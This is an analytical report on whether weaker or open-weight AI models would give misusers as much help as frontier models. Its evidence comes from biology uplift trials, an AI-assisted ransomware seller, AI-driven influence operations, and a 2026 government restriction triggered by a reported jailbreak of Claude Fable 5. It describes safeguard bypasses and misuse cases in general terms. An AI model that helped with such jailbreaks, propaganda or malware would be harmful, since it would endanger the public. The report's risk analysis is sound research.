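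Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research group Active Site, tested the third ability. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and put them in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus. They were given objectives but no instructions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

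The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five people without them (6.6%) did. The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting the models to raise success from 18.8% to 40.4%, and a panel of experts and forecasters predicted a rise from 12% to 27%. Far fewer people succeeded, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

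The other measures were more favourable to the models. On one task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but those with models finished about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and more people with models than without completed the step in 21 cases. The researchers then pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that they helped at all. They designed this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

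The results give some support to both sides of the tacit-knowledge debate. More than half of the internet-only group completed a task that experts had expected to be hard without a mentor, which fits the claim that basic skills are easy to learn. But very few people in either group completed the whole core sequence. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it could show them what to do. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less confident that the models were helping, while people without them became more confident that a model would have helped.

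The two trials measured different things, so their figures of 4.16 and 1.42 are not directly comparable. They still show that it would be misleading to infer practical success from test scores. Active Site's trial was easier than a real project in some ways, because it supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project.

### What a comparison with the internet leaves open

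Both trials compared frontier models with the internet, which doesn't show how much a weaker model would have helped. Suppose that 5% of novices complete a laboratory project with the internet alone and 15% with a frontier model. The argument that a weaker model would suffice is nearly right if 14% would have succeeded with an older free model, but badly wrong if only 6% would have. In either case, a trial without a group using the older model would show only that the frontier model tripled the success rate.

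Adding that group would require a much larger trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 6% and 15%, it would need about 180 people in each group, more than Active Site's trial had altogether. Showing that two models are equally useful would take even more people.

A finding that a model adds nothing beyond what the internet offers counts against the claim that the model is dangerous. If the frontier models of 2025 did little for novices in a laboratory, then weaker models of that time probably did little too, and there was not much marginal risk. But this doesn't support the premise that a weaker model would suffice, because nobody has shown that a weaker model could do the job. The distinction matters when a better model arrives, because that model might be the first to be capable enough, whereas it might add little if weaker models had already been enough.

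### Why a result for one generation does not settle the next

A later analysis of the Active Site trial suggests how this could happen. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. On one task, 60 participants got as far as asking for materials, and the trial counted 56 of them as having made the right choices. According to the notebooks, only 29 of them went on to use a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded.

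Much of what looked like a lack of manual skill may therefore have been bad planning, which the models should have been able to correct. If all 60 had used a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who did, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the 29 may also have been better at the practical work. But it shows how a model could have a large effect on this task just by giving better advice, even if it couldn't guide anyone's hands.

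Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and that the older models coped much worse with badly written questions, which beginners are especially likely to write. The team, from SecureBio and RAND, therefore thinks a new trial could find more uplift. That prediction is about novices in a laboratory, who may not follow better advice.

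Hong and colleagues had cautioned against using their result to estimate the worst that a frontier model could do. Some newer models had specialised training in biology, and people were getting better at using AI. Neither change would have helped anyone who still couldn't do the manual work, so the null result is still some evidence about manual skill. It is much weaker evidence about planning, because the models have since improved at it.

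### Anthropic's comparisons between models

Only one of these trials, run by Anthropic, compared people using a frontier model with people using a weaker one on the same task. Anthropic describes it in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's safety tests. Biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory procedure. Six had only the internet, ten also had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had a version of Mythos Preview without safeguards. Graders checked each procedure for 18 critical failures, any of which would have made it fail.

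The procedures written with Mythos averaged 4.3 critical failures, and those written with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic says the Mythos group did significantly better than the internet-only group, but it does not say that the Mythos group did significantly better than the Opus 4.6 group. An earlier trial gives some idea of how much such averages can vary. Ten biologists with Claude Opus 4.5, an older model than Opus 4.6, averaged 5.6 failures, one fewer than the Opus 4.6 group. They had the same 16 hours spread over four days instead of three, which may have helped, but the difference may also be due to chance.

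A gap of 2.3 failures could matter a great deal. If each critical failure were equally likely and independent of the others, a procedure with an average of 4.3 would have none about once in 140 attempts, and one with an average of 6.6 about once in 3,700. Real failures are unlikely to follow that pattern, and nobody in the trial came close to a complete procedure. The best procedures written with Mythos and with Opus 4.6 each had two critical failures. The weaker model was therefore as good for the most successful user but seems to have been worse for the average one.

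Mythos also wrote five procedures with no biologist involved, and these averaged 4.0 failures, about as good as the procedures from biologists who used it. The biologists' training therefore seems to have added little to the written procedures. A novice who copied the model's output might have done about as well in this trial, but would still have had to carry out the work, which Anthropic says is difficult even for experts with a perfect procedure.

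In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to write detailed plans for a biological catastrophe. Expert graders found technical gaps in even the highest-rated plans and judged the results consistent with those from earlier models. This supports the argument from a weaker model for that exercise, but only because none of the models was good enough.

Anthropic looked for skill substitution more directly with Mythos 5. It paired each of six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, with an expert in using language models, and asked each pair to solve a defensive problem in plant biology. Two of the three non-specialist pairs produced better strategies than all three specialist pairs. The pairs took 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

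Anthropic thought the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but with only six pairs, non-specialists could have taken both of the top two places even if specialists were still somewhat better. If specialist knowledge made no difference, this would happen one time in five. No group used a weaker model, so the exercise cannot show whether Mythos 5 was needed. All the participants had doctorates, and each had an expert to operate the model, so the exercise is also weak evidence about how an untrained person would do alone.

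### Open-weight models in 2026

The best open-weight models now score close to frontier models on written questions about laboratory problems. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), tied for third among 13 models. SecureBio found the same score for a pre-release OpenAI model, which outperformed every expert who had taken the test.

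| Model | VCT score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% | Anthropic |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 52% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| OpenAI pre-release model | 52% | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47% | Anthropic |
| Human experts | 22% | Anthropic |

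Different organisations ran these tests, possibly with different settings, so gaps of a few points mean little. DeepSeek's score is still far above the experts' and only a little below Mythos Preview's. If someone claims that a new model poses a risk because it can answer difficult virology questions better than a virologist, it is correct to reply that a freely downloadable model can too.

That is not true of every open-weight model. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes an open model from Meta that was roughly level with human experts on the text-only VCT questions and on a second test, about human pathogens. Its scores were no better than those of other open models. On the second test, all 13 models in the Beam comparison scored between 48% and 61%, and experts scored 31%. Anyone making the argument should therefore say which open model they mean.

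Weaker models also often refuse less. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 open and closed models with questions they should refuse. Refusal rates ranged from under 10% to nearly 100%, and many of the models that seldom refused were older or smaller. As with cyberattacks, a weaker model may therefore be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that refuses.

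Models with nearly equal scores on written questions may still differ in how much practical help they give. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a test of how well models interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. OpenAI designed it because everyday work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images that older tests tend to leave out. OpenAI reports improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. The test is closer to what a beginner needs from a model, but it still tests the model alone. OpenAI's study of its open-weight gpt-oss models did the same, comparing them with other models but not with people using those models.

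None of the human trials gave one group an open-weight model and another a frontier model. In biology, the evidence that a weaker model would suffice is therefore strong for answering questions, mixed for writing procedures, and missing for laboratory work. The only direct comparison on writing procedures involved two closed models.

### A low-skilled ransomware seller

It is easier to see AI substituting for skill in cybercrime than in biology. In its August 2025 threat report, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to develop several versions of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. He sold them to other criminals for $400 to $1,200 each. Anthropic concluded that he appeared to depend on AI to produce working software and could not have written or fixed its essential parts without Claude.

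This was a real crime, so there was no comparison group. Anthropic inferred the limits of the man's skill from how he used Claude and did not test whether he would have managed with a weaker model. Criminals had been selling ransomware long before language models existed, so some of his customers could have bought it elsewhere. The case is good evidence that an unskilled person could become a supplier, but it does not show how much extra harm followed.

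The argument that a weaker model would suffice is probably stronger for this crime now than it was then, because attackers were using cheap open models by the time of the NCSC's November 2026 warning.

The ransomware seller and the novices in Active Site's laboratory used models from about the same period, but their experiences were very different. Claude could write the software for the seller, who could run it within seconds and paste any error message back into the conversation. A novice had to do the laboratory work by hand, might wait days for a result, and then had to describe what had gone wrong before a model could help.

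## Scale and cost in influence operations

In an influence operation, people try to sway public opinion or a political outcome while hiding who they are. The argument that a weaker AI model would suffice looks stronger here than in biology or cybersecurity, because language models mainly supply text, which propagandists have seldom lacked. Propagandists don't need a laboratory or access to anyone's network, and they can usually write well enough already. Their difficulty is getting people to read and believe what they write.

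### What an operation needs

Suppose a government wants to turn voters in a neighbouring country against a trade deal. It needs content, such as posts, articles and cartoons, and accounts or websites that seem to belong to local people. It also needs distribution, which may come from followers, advertising or a newspaper willing to print a stranger's article. The people it reaches then have to pay attention, and some of them have to change their minds.

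A language model can write and translate nearly all the text for an influence operation. It can invent a plausible biography for a fake account, but it can't give the account any followers. A better model may change more readers' minds if its text is more convincing.

Suppose an influence operation spends $20,000 a month on writers and $80,000 on accounts and advertising. Replacing the writers with a free model saves $20,000, which buys a quarter more accounts and advertising. A frontier model cannot save that money again, so it adds to the harm only if its text persuades more readers or if it can take over some of the work that costs the other $80,000.

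### Cheap text and scarce readers

Passable text has been cheap to produce for years. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey experiment in which Americans read articles by either foreign propagandists or GPT-3, a model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. Measured by readers' agreement with the propaganda's claims, GPT-3 could write highly persuasive text. Zelikman's fear that anyone could use GPT-2 to produce endless posts without paying writers had therefore become realistic well before today's frontier models.

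Distribution is harder to obtain. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how a user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, generated seven tweets with a single prompt. Investigators found six of them on X. The most viewed had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Six tweets are a small sample, but the comparison is unusually clean because the same model wrote them all from the same prompt. A better model would hardly have increased the smaller account's reach.

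### Single messages

If frontier models wrote much more persuasive text than weaker models, they would add risk even if distribution stayed the same. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested whether they do in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024; journal publication 2025). The researchers had 24 models write 720 messages of about 150 to 250 words on ten US political issues. They then randomly assigned 25,982 American adults to read a model's message, a human's message or nothing, and asked participants how far they agreed with the position in question. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 percentage points.

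Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasiveness rose with the logarithm of a model's size. Their fitted slope implies a gain of about 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. They call this sharply diminishing returns because each further 2.9 points requires another tenfold increase. But 2.9 points is half the average effect, which seems hard to reconcile with their conclusion that frontier models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of the size or smaller.

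This seems to be because the weakest models often failed at the task, writing garbled or off-topic text that persuaded nobody. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for this, the remaining effect of size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. They had not planned that analysis in advance, so it deserves some caution, but direct comparisons support the same conclusion. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, which they assumed had at least 300 billion parameters, were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion. No model significantly outperformed the human writers.

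A model therefore has to be good enough to write a coherent message on the right subject, and extra size beyond that point seems to add little. Small open-weight models had reached that point by 2024. For short political messages in English, premise 4 of the argument, that attackers would do as well with the weaker model, is close to true.

### Conversations

Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can also answer objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a given position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to it remained a month later.

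Size mattered less than what developers did with a model afterwards. Post-training is the further training that a model receives after it has learned from its main body of text, and prompting means the instructions it gets before a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated these gains:

| Change | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in the main training | 1.59 |
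| A newer GPT-4o in place of an older one thought to be the same size | 3.50 |
| A prompt to argue from facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Tailoring the conversation to the individual | 0.43 |

The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are both probably much larger. Overall capability is therefore a poor guide to how persuasive a model is. The extra persuasion also came with lower accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o was told to rely on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

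The most relevant result concerns Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. It moved opinion by about 6 points with ordinary training and about 9 with methods aimed at persuasion, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg concludes in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that very small, widely available models can be tuned to match huge proprietary ones.

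However, training Llama models to imitate successful conversations brought no significant gain in persuasion. The gain came from a second model that picked the best of Llama's possible replies. This second model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on 56,283 conversations with participants. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can match a much larger one within such a system, but not that somebody with only the small model could do so. The newer version of GPT-4o in the study was also 3.5 points better than the August 2024 version, so the assisted small model would probably have fallen short of it.

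Even with these qualifications, the two studies weaken the claim that a new model will be much more persuasive just because it is larger. But in both, Hackenburg and colleagues warned that the low cost of persuasive models could let a wider range of people run influence campaigns. A frontier model's marginal risk may therefore be small even if the absolute risk is large.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

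Researchers supply the audience in an experiment, but Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DCWeekly.org, a real propaganda site with ties to Russia that had started using AI. The BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed the site in December 2023. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, Wack's team examined nearly 23,000 articles from before and after the site adopted AI and found that output had doubled. Dolan (2025), in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, reports that the articles seemed no less credible or persuasive than before.

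This finding supports the argument well. The study came out in April 2025, so the site's model was weaker than those of late 2026, and it was good enough to double output without an obvious loss of quality. But other things at the site may have changed at the same time, and twice as many articles do not necessarily attract twice as many readers. The study also did not compare the site's model with a better one.

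### What the threat reports say about reach

OpenAI rates many of the operations it disrupts on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation has spread, from 1 to 6. An operation in Category 1 stays on one platform and finds no wider audience, while one in Category 4 gets its material into the mainstream media. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reports that none of the company's first five cases scored above 2. Some later operations got further:

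| Operation | OpenAI's report | Main use of ChatGPT | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five cases | May 2024 | Posts and comments | 2 or lower |
| Defence of an alleged cult leader in Argentina | February 2026 | Articles and comments | Low 4 |
| Pro-Russian articles in Africa | February 2026 | Articles and posts | Low 4 |
| Rybar | February 2026 | Posts, comments and translations | High 3 |
| Chinese campaigns about AI and tariffs | June 2026 | Comments and images | 1 |
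| Russian front organisation in Latin America | October 2026 | Internal reports | 5 |

This table does not show that better models produced more successful propaganda. The two Category 4 operations did poorly on social media, and OpenAI gave them that rating because news sites published some of their articles. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the Russian operation in Latin America was the first Category 5 operation OpenAI had disrupted, and that its operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior.

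That operation ran a supposed research centre whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, writes that much of the centre's published work seemed to be the employees' own research. The operators also used ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and at least some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. But most of the operation's credibility came from employees who thought their jobs were real, and a better model would not have provided those people.

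The same OpenAI report describes an Iranian operation that used seven fake journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operation's social media comments, which its operators could produce in batches, drew little attention. OpenAI said that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI had made some of the work easier.

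An elaborate deception doesn't guarantee an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake expert institute with copied academic work and an index of national sovereignty. The institute seems to have reached relatively few people.

### When a model refuses

The clearest test of whether propagandists can do without a particular model came from China. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. According to OpenAI's February 2026 report, the wider effort employed hundreds of people and ran Chinese open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and Qwen,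 on its own computers.

The refusal evidently did not stop the campaign, but the campaign achieved little. Its YouTube videos had single-digit view counts, its tweets typically got no response, and its most popular image on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. ChatGPT might have produced a better plan, but there is no sign that poor planning held the campaign back. The user reported that the platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

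Some operators still prefer closed American models. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably based in China, that used VPNs to get round OpenAI's ban on access from the country, although they could have used Chinese open-weight models at home. OpenAI says it cannot tell why. They may have been used to ChatGPT, or they may have found it better at the work, which would mean the models were not fully interchangeable. Either way, their operations got little or no engagement.

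Operators also move between companies. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an operation Anthropic had exposed earlier that year was linked to someone whose previous operation OpenAI had disrupted. The person behind the pro-Russian articles in Africa used ChatGPT alongside Google's Gemini. One company's ban may therefore do little more than send an operator to another.

These reports have a large gap because an AI company mostly sees the operations that use its own models. OpenAI learned of the Takaichi campaign only because someone asked ChatGPT to edit the paperwork. A group that used only open-weight models, and made no such mistake, would be missing from the record, and it might be more successful than the ones that got caught. Tisler (2026), in *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence*, says reports by technology companies and independent monitors offer only a glimpse of how foreign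 adversaries are changing their tactics. AI companies also have some interest in finding that their models made little difference.

### The 2026 midterm elections

In mid-October, before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, Drozdiak (2026) reported in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* that Russia had been the most aggressive of the three countries online. Officials worried that foreign governments would use models such as ChatGPT and Claude to plan large campaigns against the elections, but it was not clear that any were doing so.

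On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its false claims. A voter who asks a chatbot about a candidate may trust the answer, so chatbots could spread a false story that would otherwise find few readers. But this depends on weaknesses in the chatbots that voters use, and the propagandist gains little from a better model of his own.

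Both accounts date from before polling day, so they document attempts and exposure but not any effect on votes.

### Whether demand sets the limit

Sceptics about AI propaganda often argue that demand limits misinformation more than supply does. People have limited time to read, and they tend to choose material that fits their existing beliefs. If there are already more false stories than anyone wants, producing ten times as many need not increase how many people read. On this view, neither a weak model nor a frontier model adds much risk by writing more.

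The best-known Russian operation fits this account. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2016 just 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the content posted by Russia's Internet Research Agency, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The paper takes the threat from AI seriously, and it notes that the agency also wanted to spread distrust. CyberScoop reports that Meta called Doppelganger, a later operation that ran fake news sites, the largest and most persistent Russian operation since 2017, but saw little sign of real people spreading its material. Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* describes a campaign that made its content with free AI tools and then wrote to hundreds of fact-checkers and news organisations to seek publicity, apparently because it had enough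 content but still needed readers.

The demand argument is much weaker when an operation has a single target. Chinese operators, for example, have used fake accounts to harass dissidents abroad. A campaign to frighten someone into silence only has to reach that person, who can hardly avoid seeing hundreds of hostile replies. More text can do more harm in such a campaign, but the text doesn't have to be good, so a weaker model would probably suffice.

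Daepp et al. (2025) interviewed people who counter propaganda in Taiwan and people who create or counter it in India. They found that deception was neither the main reason for using AI in propaganda nor the main way it had an effect. A study that counts only how many people believed a false claim could therefore miss much of the propaganda's influence.

Cheaper text could also increase the number of operations, which is the first factor in the formula for expected harm. C. Shawn Eib of Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, said in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI was lowering the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer influence services. If readers' attention is the limit, many of these firms will compete for the same readers, and total harm will grow more slowly than the number of firms. Free models already provide most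 of this saving, so a more expensive frontier model would add little to it.

### Long conversations

Conversation is the most promising way for a better model to make a difference, but even fewer people are willing to have a political conversation with a model than to read a message. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a written message, so 71 conversations would shift opinion about as much as 100 people reading the message. The propagandist would do better to post the message unless at least 71 of every 100 readers would also stay for a nine-minute political discussion. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants and say it is unclear how many people would have such conversations voluntarily.

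How much conversation adds to persuasion is also uncertain. Argyle (2025) found no evidence that interacting with an AI, or receiving a message tailored to the reader, was much more persuasive than a single generic message. That experiment was smaller than Hackenburg's, so it might have missed a moderate difference. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes another study, in which about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. None of these studies measured the effect of talking to the same chatbot for months, and Hackenburg's limited conversations to ten turns.

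Fraud cases provide some evidence about longer contact with targets. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that combined an AI chatbot with human operators using ChatGPT. The scammers' own messages, which OpenAI could not verify, suggest they may have been in touch with hundreds of targets at a time. Paid advertisements brought in the targets, who had a reason to keep talking because they hoped to meet someone. Few targets of an influence operation about a trade deal would have as strong a reason to talk to a stranger.

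If people talked with a model at length, the choice of model could matter more than it does for a single post. Llama 3.1 8B was about a third less persuasive without its helper, even in short conversations. Over months, a weaker model might also contradict itself or forget what someone had told it, and small mistakes would accumulate much as they do over the many steps of a cyberattack.

### Other languages

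Both of Hackenburg's studies used English-speaking participants. A small model that writes good English may write stilted Tagalog, and the studies did not measure how much less persuasive stilted writing would be. Models have made it easier to work in several languages. The Chinese groups that OpenAI banned in 2026 asked ChatGPT for posts in English, Italian, Japanese and traditional Chinese, and the operation in Argentina translated articles from Russian into Argentinian Spanish.

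The campaign against Takaichi suggests that writing idiomatically can be difficult for an influence operation, and that better language may not be enough for it to succeed. Its first Japanese hashtag was unidiomatic, and some weeks later accounts posting the same images switched to a more natural version. There is no evidence that an open-weight model wrote the first version or that a frontier model corrected it. One YouTube channel used both hashtags, but none of the three copies of its video had more than four views by late November, too few for the quality of the Japanese to matter much.

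### Agents that run the accounts

A model would change the economics much more if it could take over the work that costs $80,000 in the earlier example. Schroeder and colleagues think malicious AI swarms could do this. They define a swarm as a group of AI agents that keep their own identities and memories, coordinate towards shared goals, adapt to people's responses, and work across platforms with little human oversight. One person might run thousands of these personas, which could join online communities, win followers and create a false impression that most people agree with them.

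Schroeder and colleagues say that their claims about these routes to harm are conditional and that the effects will depend on how platforms, governments and the public respond. Rand and Summerfield, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on Hackenburg's study of conversations, so the forecast comes partly from people who have measured AI persuasion. But those measurements cover one model talking to one willing person. They don't show that thousands of agents could build an audience undetected, or that people surrounded by those agents would change their votes.

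Some evidence already supports part of the forecast. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. They infer that the network is aimed mainly at the software that gathers training text for language models. Its propaganda could in time reach people who never see the original sites, though, as with the Talarico video, that would depend on other people's models.

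The argument that a weaker model would suffice is least secure for agents that run accounts, because passing as the same person for six months while a platform looks for fakes is much harder than writing one good post. Open-weight models may turn out to be good enough for this too, and Schroeder and colleagues say that releasing them lowers the barriers. The operations on record so far depend heavily on people. The Chinese effort that ran its own open-weight models needed hundreds of staff, and nobody has published a test of how many of those staff a frontier model could replace.

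## The June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5

Propagandists who lose access to one model can usually switch to another. In June 2026, after the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models, the company argued that the same was true of people looking for certain software flaws. AISLE had used this argument against Anthropic in April. Anthropic's version was narrower than most because the government was reacting to one report, and the company could test other models on that report's contents.

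### From release to return

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work, while Fable 5 was for the general public. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Fable 5 would pass certain questions, including some about cybersecurity and biology, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

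On Thursday evening Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Officials say they spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

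The Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5.21 that afternoon. It used export controls, which limit the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says that the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

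On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable became available worldwide again the next day, 19 days after the directive. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic had agreed with the Commerce Department to add new safeguards.

### Anthropic's comparison

Anthropic set out its defence on the evening of the directive. It said it had seen the technique identify a small number of minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. By then the company had tested other models on both parts of the report:

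| What Fable did in Amazon's report | Models that could do the same, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Found several flaws | Many weaker models, among them Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Demonstrated how to exploit one flaw | All eight models tested: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |

This is better evidence than a general claim that weaker models are good at hacking, which may refer to an easier kind of hacking than the kind that worries the government. Anthropic avoided that problem by comparing the same output on the same task. The comparison also helps establish the other premises. Attackers could already get these models, and Kimi K2.7 is open-weight. If GPT-5.5 needed no bypass, it may even have been easier to use than Fable. An attacker who wanted only what was in Amazon's report would then have gained nothing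 from Fable.

But Anthropic reported only that the other models "could" find the flaws, not how many tries they needed or how many false alarms they raised. A model that reports a flaw whether or not there is one, as three did in AISLE's tests, would appear to match Fable on any list of real flaws.

The choice of flaws also matters. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says the researchers used public code with recorded flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. A model may have read about a recorded flaw during training, so it may find the flaw by remembering it. Planted flaws avoid that problem, but they may be easier to find than a flaw that experts have missed for decades. Equal performance on these examples is therefore weak evidence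 that models would do equally well on undiscovered flaws, which are worth more to an attacker.

### What else the bypass might have unlocked

Suppose a tenant finds a way to copy his building's keys and demonstrates it by opening the bicycle shed. The landlord replies that the shed has never had a working lock. The landlord is right that the bicycles are no less safe than before, but he still needs to find out whether the copied key opens the flats.

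The government was concerned about the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, which officials said the workaround opened, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. If the workaround gave access to everything Mythos 5 could do, it hardly matters that GPT-5.5 could reproduce the few examples in Amazon's report.

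Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. Researchers could check this by testing Fable with the technique on tasks where Mythos 5 does much better than weaker models, to see whether Fable does as well as Mythos or only as well as the weaker models. The browser flaws in ExploitBench, for example, were suitable because Mythos Preview had done far better on them than GPT-5.5. Anthropic reported no such test, and the officials who made the broader claim to reporters offered no technical evidence for it.

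The number of bypasses is also uncertain. Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential bypass, and Anthropic's comparison covers only Amazon's report. Fox Business attributes the workaround to Amazon and five other companies. If any of the other five found a different bypass, Anthropic's results would not apply to it.

Other testers had also made progress against Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's own documentation for the model, which CNAS cites, AISI found a bypass for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer work by AI agents within days. Anthropic said nobody had found a universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful cyber tasks. That is some reason to think Amazon's bypass was narrow too, but it is not a test of what that bypass could do.

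### What outsiders said

Moussouris thought the response was disproportionate. She described the work in Amazon's report as what defenders need from any capable model, and thought removing that ability would make the model worse at defence. Her assessment is the best outside evidence for Anthropic's account, because she seems to have been the only independent expert to read the report. She could tell from the report what the researchers had obtained, but not what they might have obtained with harder tasks.

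Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that about 100 security professionals signed it, including people from Nvidia, Google and Adobe. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos says nobody could give Fable the whole core of the Linux operating system and ask for every security flaw, and that Amazon did not claim that anyone could. He thinks only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks.

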